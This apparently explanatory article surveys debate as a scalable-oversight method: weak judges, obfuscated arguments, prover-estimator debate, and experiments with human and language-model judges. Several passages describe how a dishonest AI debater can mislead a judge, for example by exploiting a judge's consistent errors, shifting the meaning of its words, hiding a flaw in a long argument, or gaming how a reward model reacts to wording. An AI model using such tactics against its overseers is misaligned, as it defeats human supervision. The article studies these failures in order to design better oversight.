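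The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob points to one that she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that operation's result and two inputs, which are one bit each. The pointer takes log₂ s bits for a computation with s operations, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits. For a million operations, that is about 23 bits.

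No judge could do much better. Each bit the judge reads can at most double the number of places the judge might look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits to be able to reach any one of them. Randomly choosing where to look saves at most a few bits.

This judge only has to follow a pointer and check one elementary operation, which is far simpler than carrying out the computation. In this model, judging is therefore much easier than debating, and the judge can be far below human level.

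The model differs greatly from a debate in ordinary language. It again gives the debaters unlimited computing power, and it requires Alice to be able to write out every step of the computation that settles the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power or when the verdict depends on human values. They also leave open what happens when the judge is a large language model, because its workings are too opaque for debaters to use in this way.

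### A judge who thinks 91 is prime

One small mistake by the judge can make the prime-counting debate fail completely. For example, a judge could be right about every number up to 100 except 91, which looks prime because it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. That judge would be 99% accurate.

Alice can now win every time by claiming that there are 26 primes, because any challenge to her total comes down to 91, which the judge believes is prime. If she honestly says 25, Bob can win by accusing her of leaving out 91. So 26 is the winning answer when both debaters play perfectly, and it follows correctly from the judge's beliefs, including the false one.

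Asking the judge several times and taking a majority vote would remove most random mistakes, but a judge who believes that 91 is prime will give the same wrong answer every time. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". The 2023 theorems allow for noise but not for consistent mistakes like this one. In slides also titled *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras list as an open problem that debaters may exploit questions that human judges systematically get wrong. Human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were still wrong more than 40% of the time after reading a debate.

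Debaters make mistakes too. Suppose Bob has a 95% chance of choosing the right half at each split, and one wrong choice loses the debate. He would catch Alice's lie about the primes up to 100 about 74% of the time. For the primes up to a billion, which take 30 splits, he would catch it only about 21% of the time, so Alice would usually get away with lying. Debaters may also face obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

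Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will achieve optimal play. They hope that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, missing some arguments but not deliberately misleading the judge. They call this hope "far from a solid argument".

### Easy to do, hard to learn

Even if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, a judge may not need less training data. Complexity theory measures the work of a judge that already knows how to judge, but a learned judge first has to work out how from examples, and a task that is easy to do can be hard to learn. For example, a program that stores a password can check a guess instantly, but someone who sees a thousand wrong guesses marked as wrong learns almost nothing about the password.

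Some evidence suggests that judging a debate is often easier than taking part in one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the same human preferences to train models that write summaries. The first trained the writer directly on the preferences. The second used the preferences to train a reward model, which scores summaries much as a learned judge scores debates, and then trained the writer on those scores. The second method worked better, even though the reward model had no information beyond the original preferences.

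The researchers tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that scoring summaries is simpler to learn than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the model writing the summaries were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as reward models of the same size as the writing model. The researchers compare this to a maze, where a model can learn to recognise a successful route from some examples that reach the exit without going through a wall, but to find a route itself, it has to learn which direction to take at every point.

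Swamy and colleagues warn that complexity theory alone does not explain this result. The usual argument is that a simple task needs fewer examples because there are fewer possible rules. But developers generally build the writer and the reward model from the same kind of network, which can represent just as many rules in either role. The advantage therefore depends on training that favours simple rules. Neural network training often seems to do this, but researchers disagree about why.

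A model can also learn to check answers that it cannot produce. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a small language model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. Given one correct and one incorrect route through a network it had not seen before, the model picked the correct one 99.3% of the time, but it could not produce a single correct route itself.

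This is the kind of gap that a weak judge needs, but the incorrect routes came from a fixed set of examples rather than an opponent trained to fool the model. Razin and colleagues also found that a small design choice affected what reward models learned. Models that calculated their scores from the probability of each word in an answer relied more on superficial features of the wording than models with a separate scoring layer, and they usually did worse on paraphrased or translated answers. Debaters could learn to exploit a judge with this weakness by changing their wording without improving their arguments.

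*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) sets out how many examples a model needs to learn to find the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning. In the simpler case, people mark the first mistake in each of a set of randomly chosen chains. The resulting guarantee covers new chains of the same kind as those in the set, but debaters keep producing different kinds as they train.

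A judge facing skilled debaters needs something closer to the paper's stronger guarantee, that the model never accepts a faulty chain of reasoning. The proof of this guarantee requires a finite set of possible reasoning steps and an expert who supplies correct reasoning for each practice problem. People could supply that reasoning for small steps, such as whether one number is prime, but not for whole arguments that are too difficult for them to check.

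## On which questions does judging stop being easier?

A weak judge can settle a debate about prime numbers because the debaters can reduce any false total to a dispute about one number. Many disagreements don't reduce to a question that simple. The judge may not understand the point that remains, or no single point may decide the answer. The debate may also end too soon, or the debaters may know that an argument is false without being able to find the mistake. A more capable judge would help with only some of these problems.

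### Concepts the judge lacks

In the functor example, the judge could rely on the form of the statements alone. Irving and colleagues also worry about arguments where form isn't enough. People routinely reason with complicated concepts that nobody knows how to turn into rules, and a judge who lacks such a concept has nothing to check.

Debate mainly checks step-by-step reasoning, but much of what experts know comes from noticing patterns. For example, an experienced physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem will stay simple and another will become a mess. The feeling may be reliable, since it comes from solving many similar problems, but the physicist can't explain it step by step. Barnes and Christiano suggest in *Debate update* that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson this way.

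*Writeup* describes an extreme case, in which the researchers tried a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky (a toy made from a long, loose spring). Videos clearly showed what the slinky did, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could easily explain why. The researchers wanted to avoid questions like this because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only argument was having seen it happen.

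The judge of such arguments has to share the expert's concepts or have some other reason to trust them. A debater can try to teach the judge but may fail. Irving and colleagues point out that a judge who doesn't understand probability may be unable to tell whether a debater has combined several pieces of evidence correctly, and future arguments may depend on methods that no human understands yet.

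The best reply is that people may not want answers that nobody can explain to them, because such answers are hard to trust. Rejecting those answers is sensible when mistakes are dangerous, but it means giving up some correct ones. A judge with more expertise could recover some of these. A machine-learned judge might have that expertise, but not if it is trained only to predict laypeople's verdicts.

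### Evidence that has to be weighed together

A debate follows one line of argument, but many conclusions depend on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the pieces combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure about other cases.

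Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show that addition is enough when the pieces of evidence are independent. The judge can then add up the evidence on a scale called log-odds, the logarithm of the odds:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose a judge is deciding whether a used car will last five more years, and starts at even odds. Three facts in the car's favour multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 2, and two facts against it divide them by 5 and 2. After each debater gives its strongest fact, the odds are 4 to 5, so the judge thinks the car has a 44% chance of lasting. After two facts each, the chance is 55%, and with all five facts it is 71%.

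Each debater should use its strongest facts first, and it doesn't matter who speaks first. If the debate stops early, the judge's error depends only on how much more unused evidence one side has than the other. The judge needs to do some arithmetic but doesn't need to know much about cars.

The method fails if the facts are not independent. If two mechanics praised the engine but one had copied the other's report, the judge would count the same evidence twice. The opponent could point this out, but the judge would have to understand why it mattered.

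Random events cause a harder version of the problem. Suppose Alice wants to show what typically happens when someone tosses a coin 20 times, and she presents 20 heads. Each toss is plausible, so Bob can't win by challenging any one of them, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a million. Here Bob can point to the running total, which drifts much further from half than it should. Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always such a clear sign. Bob could instead present another plausible sequence that leads to a different answer, but a dishonest debater could do the same against a fair example. They left the problem open.

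Debaters can also state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. This requires a change to the scoring. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the judge picks the better prediction each time, a debater who says 99.99% beats an honest one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. They solve this by scoring the probabilities themselves. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 points more than the honest one in each of those 98 cases and about 5.3 points less in each of the other two, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

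### More facts than the debate has room for

Kovařík and Carey study the length of debates with a simple model called feature debate, inspired by the experiment with handwritten digits. A list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, describes the world. The correct answer, also a number between 0 and 1, depends on some of the features. Each debater proposes an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each. They always reveal features truthfully, because the judge could check and punish a lie.

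The judge knows in advance how likely every possible combination of features is and updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal. If the judge's final estimate is e and the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's score is

|e − a₂| − |e − a₁|

and the second debater's score is the negative of this. Each therefore wants its own answer to be closer to the judge's final estimate.

If the correct answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge then learns the truth whatever the opponent does, so each debater's best strategy is to give the correct answer. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate's result can be almost completely wrong.

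Suppose a regulator approves a drug only if it passes four independent tests, and only one drug in 100 passes any given test. A particular drug has passed all four. In a debate with three turns each, the honest debater reveals three of the passes while the liar reveals irrelevant facts. The judge still thinks the drug has only a 1% chance of having passed the fourth test, and so is 99% sure of the wrong answer. The judge's error approaches its maximum of 1 as the chance of passing that last test gets smaller.

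This judge calculates perfectly but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. A shrewder judge would notice that the liar never mentioned the fourth test, although a failure there would have won the liar the debate.

In another of their examples, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1. Four hidden coins can stand in for the features, with heads as 1. After the judge sees three of the coins, its estimate is still ½, although the true answer is 0 or 1, because the last coin is equally likely to make the number of heads odd or even. If the judge instead expects almost every coin to be tails, each newly revealed head makes it confidently change sides.

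A dishonest debater can also waste time. Bob might reveal that a patient is allergic to an ingredient in the drug, and Alice then has to spend a turn explaining that there is a version without it. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater can construct an objection that takes many turns to answer.

A debate may be too short if the order of speaking makes a large difference to the result. If the judge ends at 0.3 when one debater speaks last and at 0.7 when the other does, even the best debaters may give answers that are wrong by 0.2 or more. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

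Longer debates would help, but letting the debaters make broader claims, which feature debate doesn't allow, is often better. Alice could say that the drug passed every test. Bob would then have to name one it failed, and the judge would need to check only that test, whether there were four tests or 4,000. For the coins, Alice could say whether each half of the row contains an odd or even number of heads, and Bob could dispute one half, as in the debate about primes.

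If a question would still take too long to settle, the right answer may be to say so. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice claiming that a game can't be decided within 100 moves. She then tries to make the game last longer than that, and Bob refutes her if he wins within 100 moves.

Broad claims save time only if the opponent can find what is wrong with them. Bob may be sure that the drug failed one of the 4,000 tests without knowing which.

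### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 while testing debate on physics questions. One person honestly defended the correct answer and another defended a worse one. At first the debaters wrote freely, in statements of up to 350 characters. Even very capable judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or kept returning to the most persuasive part of their case.

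The researchers therefore gave the debates more structure. In each round, both debaters made a few short claims and objected to each other's, and the next round was about one of the disputed objections. This made it harder for debaters to change the subject, but a dishonest debater could still change what its words meant.

In a debate about an iceberg containing a large air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water after the air escapes, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked.

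The researchers' answer was **cross-examination**, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which step was later attacked, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. If it says "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the claim that the tub overflows. If it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily copy an AI debater, but for human debaters the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer.

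Cross-examination seemed to help with ambiguity, but it doesn't solve **obfuscated arguments**, whose flaws neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two primes. The honest debater can use a standard test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of the two claims about factors is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning where the factors are, which is much harder than showing that they exist.

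A debater can construct such an argument for almost any false claim F. It chooses a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these assertions is false:

- If A is true, it doesn't imply F, because F is false.
- If A is false, the first assertion is false. (In formal logic, the second then counts as true.)

The debater can split each assertion in the same way, which doubles their number but leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and picking one at random has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the false one. Cross-examination doesn't help, because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either, and it can commit to every assertion and answer every question consistently.

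The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest arguments can be long too. In one honest argument about the physics questions, the debaters had written out around 30 steps, which was less than half of the total. At the final steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. One debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere, and almost every step anyone checks is correct whichever debater is right.

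Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. In the discussion below the post, they said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence that the problem exists is therefore stronger than the evidence of how often it would occur. But people found these arguments without being trained to, and debaters trained to win might find them more easily.

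### Estimating where the flaw might be

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument, but this isn't always possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation short enough for an AI system may be too long to write out in a form that lets a person judge every step. The debaters then have to break the problem into parts and examine only some of them, which makes obfuscation possible.

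*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true and how they depend on each other, rather than find a false one. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and they continue until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.

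Alice can't earn much from a flaw that she can't locate herself, because she earns points when she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, and more points the larger the error is. Suppose she offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that one of them is false and gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a mistake again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 percentage point.

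Honest arguments have to withstand the same treatment, which requires **stability**. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. When a claim needs a majority of papers and two-thirds support it, ρ is 4 because, as before, a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn it. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error in each step could then make the conclusion certain to be false, if exactly one step is always wrong.

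If Alice knows the correct answer and has a stable argument that she understands, she can win whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, a suitable Bob can keep her average score low even when her argument is unstable. The rules therefore reject some true arguments to avoid accepting false ones. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, because one wrong step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a computer could check the mathematical parts of an argument and the debate could cover the rest.

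The guarantee is limited in practice because Bob's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the correct answers, so it doesn't show that training would produce him. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

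The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions. The rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is fragile, work for each individual question. Bob still randomly chooses which claim to examine, but he is more likely to choose claims that matter more to the conclusion.

This can still take many debates. Suppose every claim depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and the argument is five levels deep. Checking everything would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. If Alice says that two-thirds of the claims at each level are true, ρ is about 4, and a single debate has at least a 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of catching a lie. About 4,700 debates, each ending in at most one human judgement, would be enough to catch it with 99% probability. The paper also proves that no other rules can do fundamentally better if the debaters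 can learn about human judgement only by asking for it.

### Would a better judge help?

| Kind of question | What limits the debate | Would a better judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| A formal inference with unfamiliar words | Very little, once the debaters have isolated the step | Hardly, because the form is enough |
| A matter of expert intuition | The judge lacks the concepts or experience | Yes, if the judge shares them |
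| A conclusion based on many pieces of evidence | The judge has to know how the pieces combine | Yes, but not if important evidence never comes up |
| An answer that depends on a great many facts | The debaters can't reveal enough of them | Somewhat, but broader claims or more time would help more |
| A long argument with one hidden flaw | Neither debater can find the flaw | No, unless the judge can find flaws that the debaters can't |

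The bootstrapping problem is most serious for questions that depend on expert intuition or complicated evidence. A judge well below human level would probably fail on these questions, and improving the judge would help considerably. With obfuscated arguments, even a human-level judge might not be enough to train honest debaters. Developers would need better rules, more robust arguments or debaters that are better at finding flaws.

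An early example from the physics experiments shows how little the judge's ability can matter. Barnes was playing both debaters on the question of which of two pipes would squirt water further. She believed that, without friction, the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue for the wrong answer. She knew everything both debaters knew and was fairly sure the second argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the mistake.

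## How capable must a judge be for debate to help?

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 article by Irving and Amanda Askell, suggests that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. They proposed a threshold, like the one in Irving's talk slides, above which debate improves a judge's verdicts and below which it worsens them. A judge above the threshold can follow arguments they could never have come up with, and can check whether the arguments are consistent with each other and with known facts. A judge below it will reward whichever debater makes the best use of their mistakes.

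Irving and Askell called the idea of a threshold only an intuition. There might be no sharp threshold but a wide middle range of judge ability in which debate sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. And people might be below it because, although they can reason about almost anything, they have many biases. Irving and Askell thought only experiments could settle the matter.

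Such experiments need questions whose answers the researchers know and the judge doesn't. They also need a fair baseline. The obvious one is the same judge's accuracy when answering alone, but many studies compare debate with consultancy instead. Researchers usually tell the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without beating a judge who gets no help.

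The debaters in the experiments below were not trained against the judge, so the results show how judges cope with people or models that are trying to win but have not had a chance to learn a particular judge's weaknesses.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of difficult questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for either a right or a wrong answer. Each argument was at most 500 characters and came with up to three short excerpts from the story. Online workers served as judges and had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between the two answers. The excerpts made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not.

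The two arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so the team tried again with rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), carefully selected judges had up to five minutes to answer each question. They got 74.8% right with the story and the excerpts, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and rebuttals. The small drop may be due to chance.

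In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) changed several things at once and got a much better result. The judges could see only short quotations from the story, which the debaters chose and the software verified as genuine. They could ask questions and decide when to stop. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The researchers didn't separately test judges without help, but before the debate the judges nearly always put the chance of each answer close to 50%.

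The judges' ability wasn't the main limit. In 46% of their mistakes, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate too soon. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy, which also suggests that the debaters' quality mattered. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project.

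Within a few months, stronger models could do the debaters' job. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to argue both sides of QuALITY questions. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. This mildly optimises the arguments but doesn't change the debater itself.

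| Judge, without access to the story | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Judging the same debates, GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 Turbo, however persuasive the debaters were. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If the threshold model is right, all of these judges were above the threshold for this kind of question, including the models that judged less well than people.

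### Why hiding a text is not the same as being smarter

A person can be at a disadvantage in an argument about a chess position because they lack information or because they lack skill. A strong player who can't see part of the board needs only a missing fact, such as where the black rook stands, to work out the rest. A beginner who can see the whole board, including the rook, still can't tell whether black is winning.

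The judges in the QuALITY experiments faced an information gap, like a strong player who can see only part of the board, rather than the capability gap a beginner faces. They could understand the stories but were not allowed to read the full text. Khan and colleagues say their debaters were stronger than the judges only in their access to information. A language model that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 76% for models that relied on the debates.

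A good quotation can close an information gap without much argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did better with the quotations alone than with the quotations and the arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had likewise found that excerpts helped but arguments didn't. Extra rounds of debate didn't help the judges in the study by Khan and colleagues either, so exposing flaws in the opponent's case may have contributed little.

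The quotations also had to be certified. Khan and colleagues note that otherwise a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out. Irving and Askell had given an extreme example, a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. No judge, however capable, could check what the debaters said about it. Many real disputes have no equivalent of a tool that certifies quotations.

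Information gaps are still worth studying. An AI agent that has spent a week on a large program will know many things about it that a judge has no time to learn, and a debate could direct the judge to the few lines that matter. But the bootstrapping problem is mainly about capability gaps, which developers can't close by giving the judge the text, as they often can with information gaps.

### Debates in which the judge can see everything

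Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of gap. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides of questions from nine tasks, and four models of different strengths judged the debates. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any advantage the debaters had came from knowledge or reasoning.

When the text was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. But all four judges, including Gemma, did best when they could read the text themselves. The results were less encouraging on the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge:

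| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The weakest judge became worse, which fits the threshold model. But that model doesn't explain the result for Gemini Pro 1.5, the best judge overall. The debaters were copies of it and had no information it lacked, and they spent half their words arguing for the wrong answer. The threshold model requires only that the judge be good enough to use the arguments, but for debate to improve a verdict, the debaters must also have something to add.

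Some of the judge's failures were basic. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge still didn't accept the point. A better debater would not have helped much in those cases, because the refutation was already in the transcript.

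These models may have been capable enough but unpractised. Developers train models mostly to answer questions, and Kenton and colleagues suspected that reading two opposed arguments was an unfamiliar task. If so, training models to judge might lower the capability they need for debate to help. Asking the judges to reason step by step before deciding did not help, and sometimes made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggested that weak judges may have relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the debate.

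The researchers also examined cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have given itself. In consultancy, where it was the only adviser, it persuaded judges about as easily when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent in debate, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often, though they also rejected more of its right ones. Rewards based on consultancy would therefore tend to reinforce the model's existing mistakes more than rewards based on debate.

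These models date from early 2024, so their places in the table are weak evidence about the judges available now. The two conditions apply to newer models too.

### People and models judging the same kind of debate

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most direct comparison of human and AI judges with no text hidden from them. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical subjects, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each subject they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unworkable.

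Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both statements, with three turns per side and at most 100 words per turn. The researchers asked the human judges, who were online participants, not to look anything up. The judges chose a statement, read the debate and then chose again.

Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 38 were right before reading and 53 were right afterwards. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, where people had a single adviser, switches in the two directions roughly cancelled out. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

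The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate probably overstates the usual benefit. These participants happened to start below 50%, so even guessing after the debate would have raised their average. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%, which is still a real improvement of roughly 10 percentage points on questions the judges knew little about.

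People could tell to some extent when they were right. In two of these groups combined, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more. Discarding the less confident verdicts would give a less noisy reward, but it would require collecting more verdicts.

Language models judged debates on the same statements. The table compares their results when the researchers assigned them no prior belief with the main human result.

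| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. The drops for two other small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, were not.

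In this table, people knew the least but gained the most from reading the debates. Gemma knew far more of the answers, yet did no better than chance after reading them. The threshold therefore can't be a matter of knowledge, and a science exam would have ranked these two judges in the wrong order. People seem to have had, and Gemma to have lacked, some ability to tell a good argument from a bad one on an unfamiliar subject.

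Carro and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the larger models. Most of the facts were probably in their training data, so a debate could teach them little and might lower their accuracy. To test whether debate can change a judge's prior beliefs, the researchers also instructed models to hold a general belief about each subject, which was false in half of the cases. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to abandon it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may just have been following the first of these instructions.

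The study has other limits. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. The stronger judges were close to the debater in ability. The questions were about facts and needed little reasoning, so the people in the study may have faced something closer to an information gap, though without certified quotations. The study is good evidence that people can use a debate to sort out unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't show how they would manage with a long proof or a complicated program.

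### A critic that judges better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues used harder problems whose answers a computer could check. These were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out an abstract rule. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge, and no model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the proposer argued for its own solution.

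The last column of the table shows how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
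| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2, not significant |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

A judge's ability to solve the problems itself doesn't explain whether debate helps it. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B could solve more than half of its problems and gained nothing.

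The fact that checking is easier than solving was also not enough for debate to help. All the stronger models were better at recognising correct solutions than at producing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing. Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic.

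The judge also had to check what the critic said. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The judges that gained from debate did their own reasoning in 91% to 100% of the debates reviewed. gpt-oss-20B did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the two sides' arguments instead of testing them.

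The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish them as a rule. Three pairings met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment can't show whether one condition alone would be enough. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is difficult to compare pairings across the two tasks.

In the programming task, replacing the critic with a second independent consultant didn't produce the same improvement for the Qwen3.5-35B judge. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rebuttals. These results suggest that in this setting the judge had to check one specific objection, such as an input on which the program fails, but didn't have to follow a long exchange.

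### Would a panel of judges do better?

If one judge isn't good enough, several might be. Irving and Askell mention Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

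For p = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, so three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach 78.4% together, and seven would reach 87.4%. But adding judges lowers accuracy when each is right less than half the time, so a panel has its own threshold at 50%. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time reach only 35.2%.

The gain depends on the judges making different mistakes. If all three are wrong about the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each judge alone. If they vote identically on half of the questions and independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

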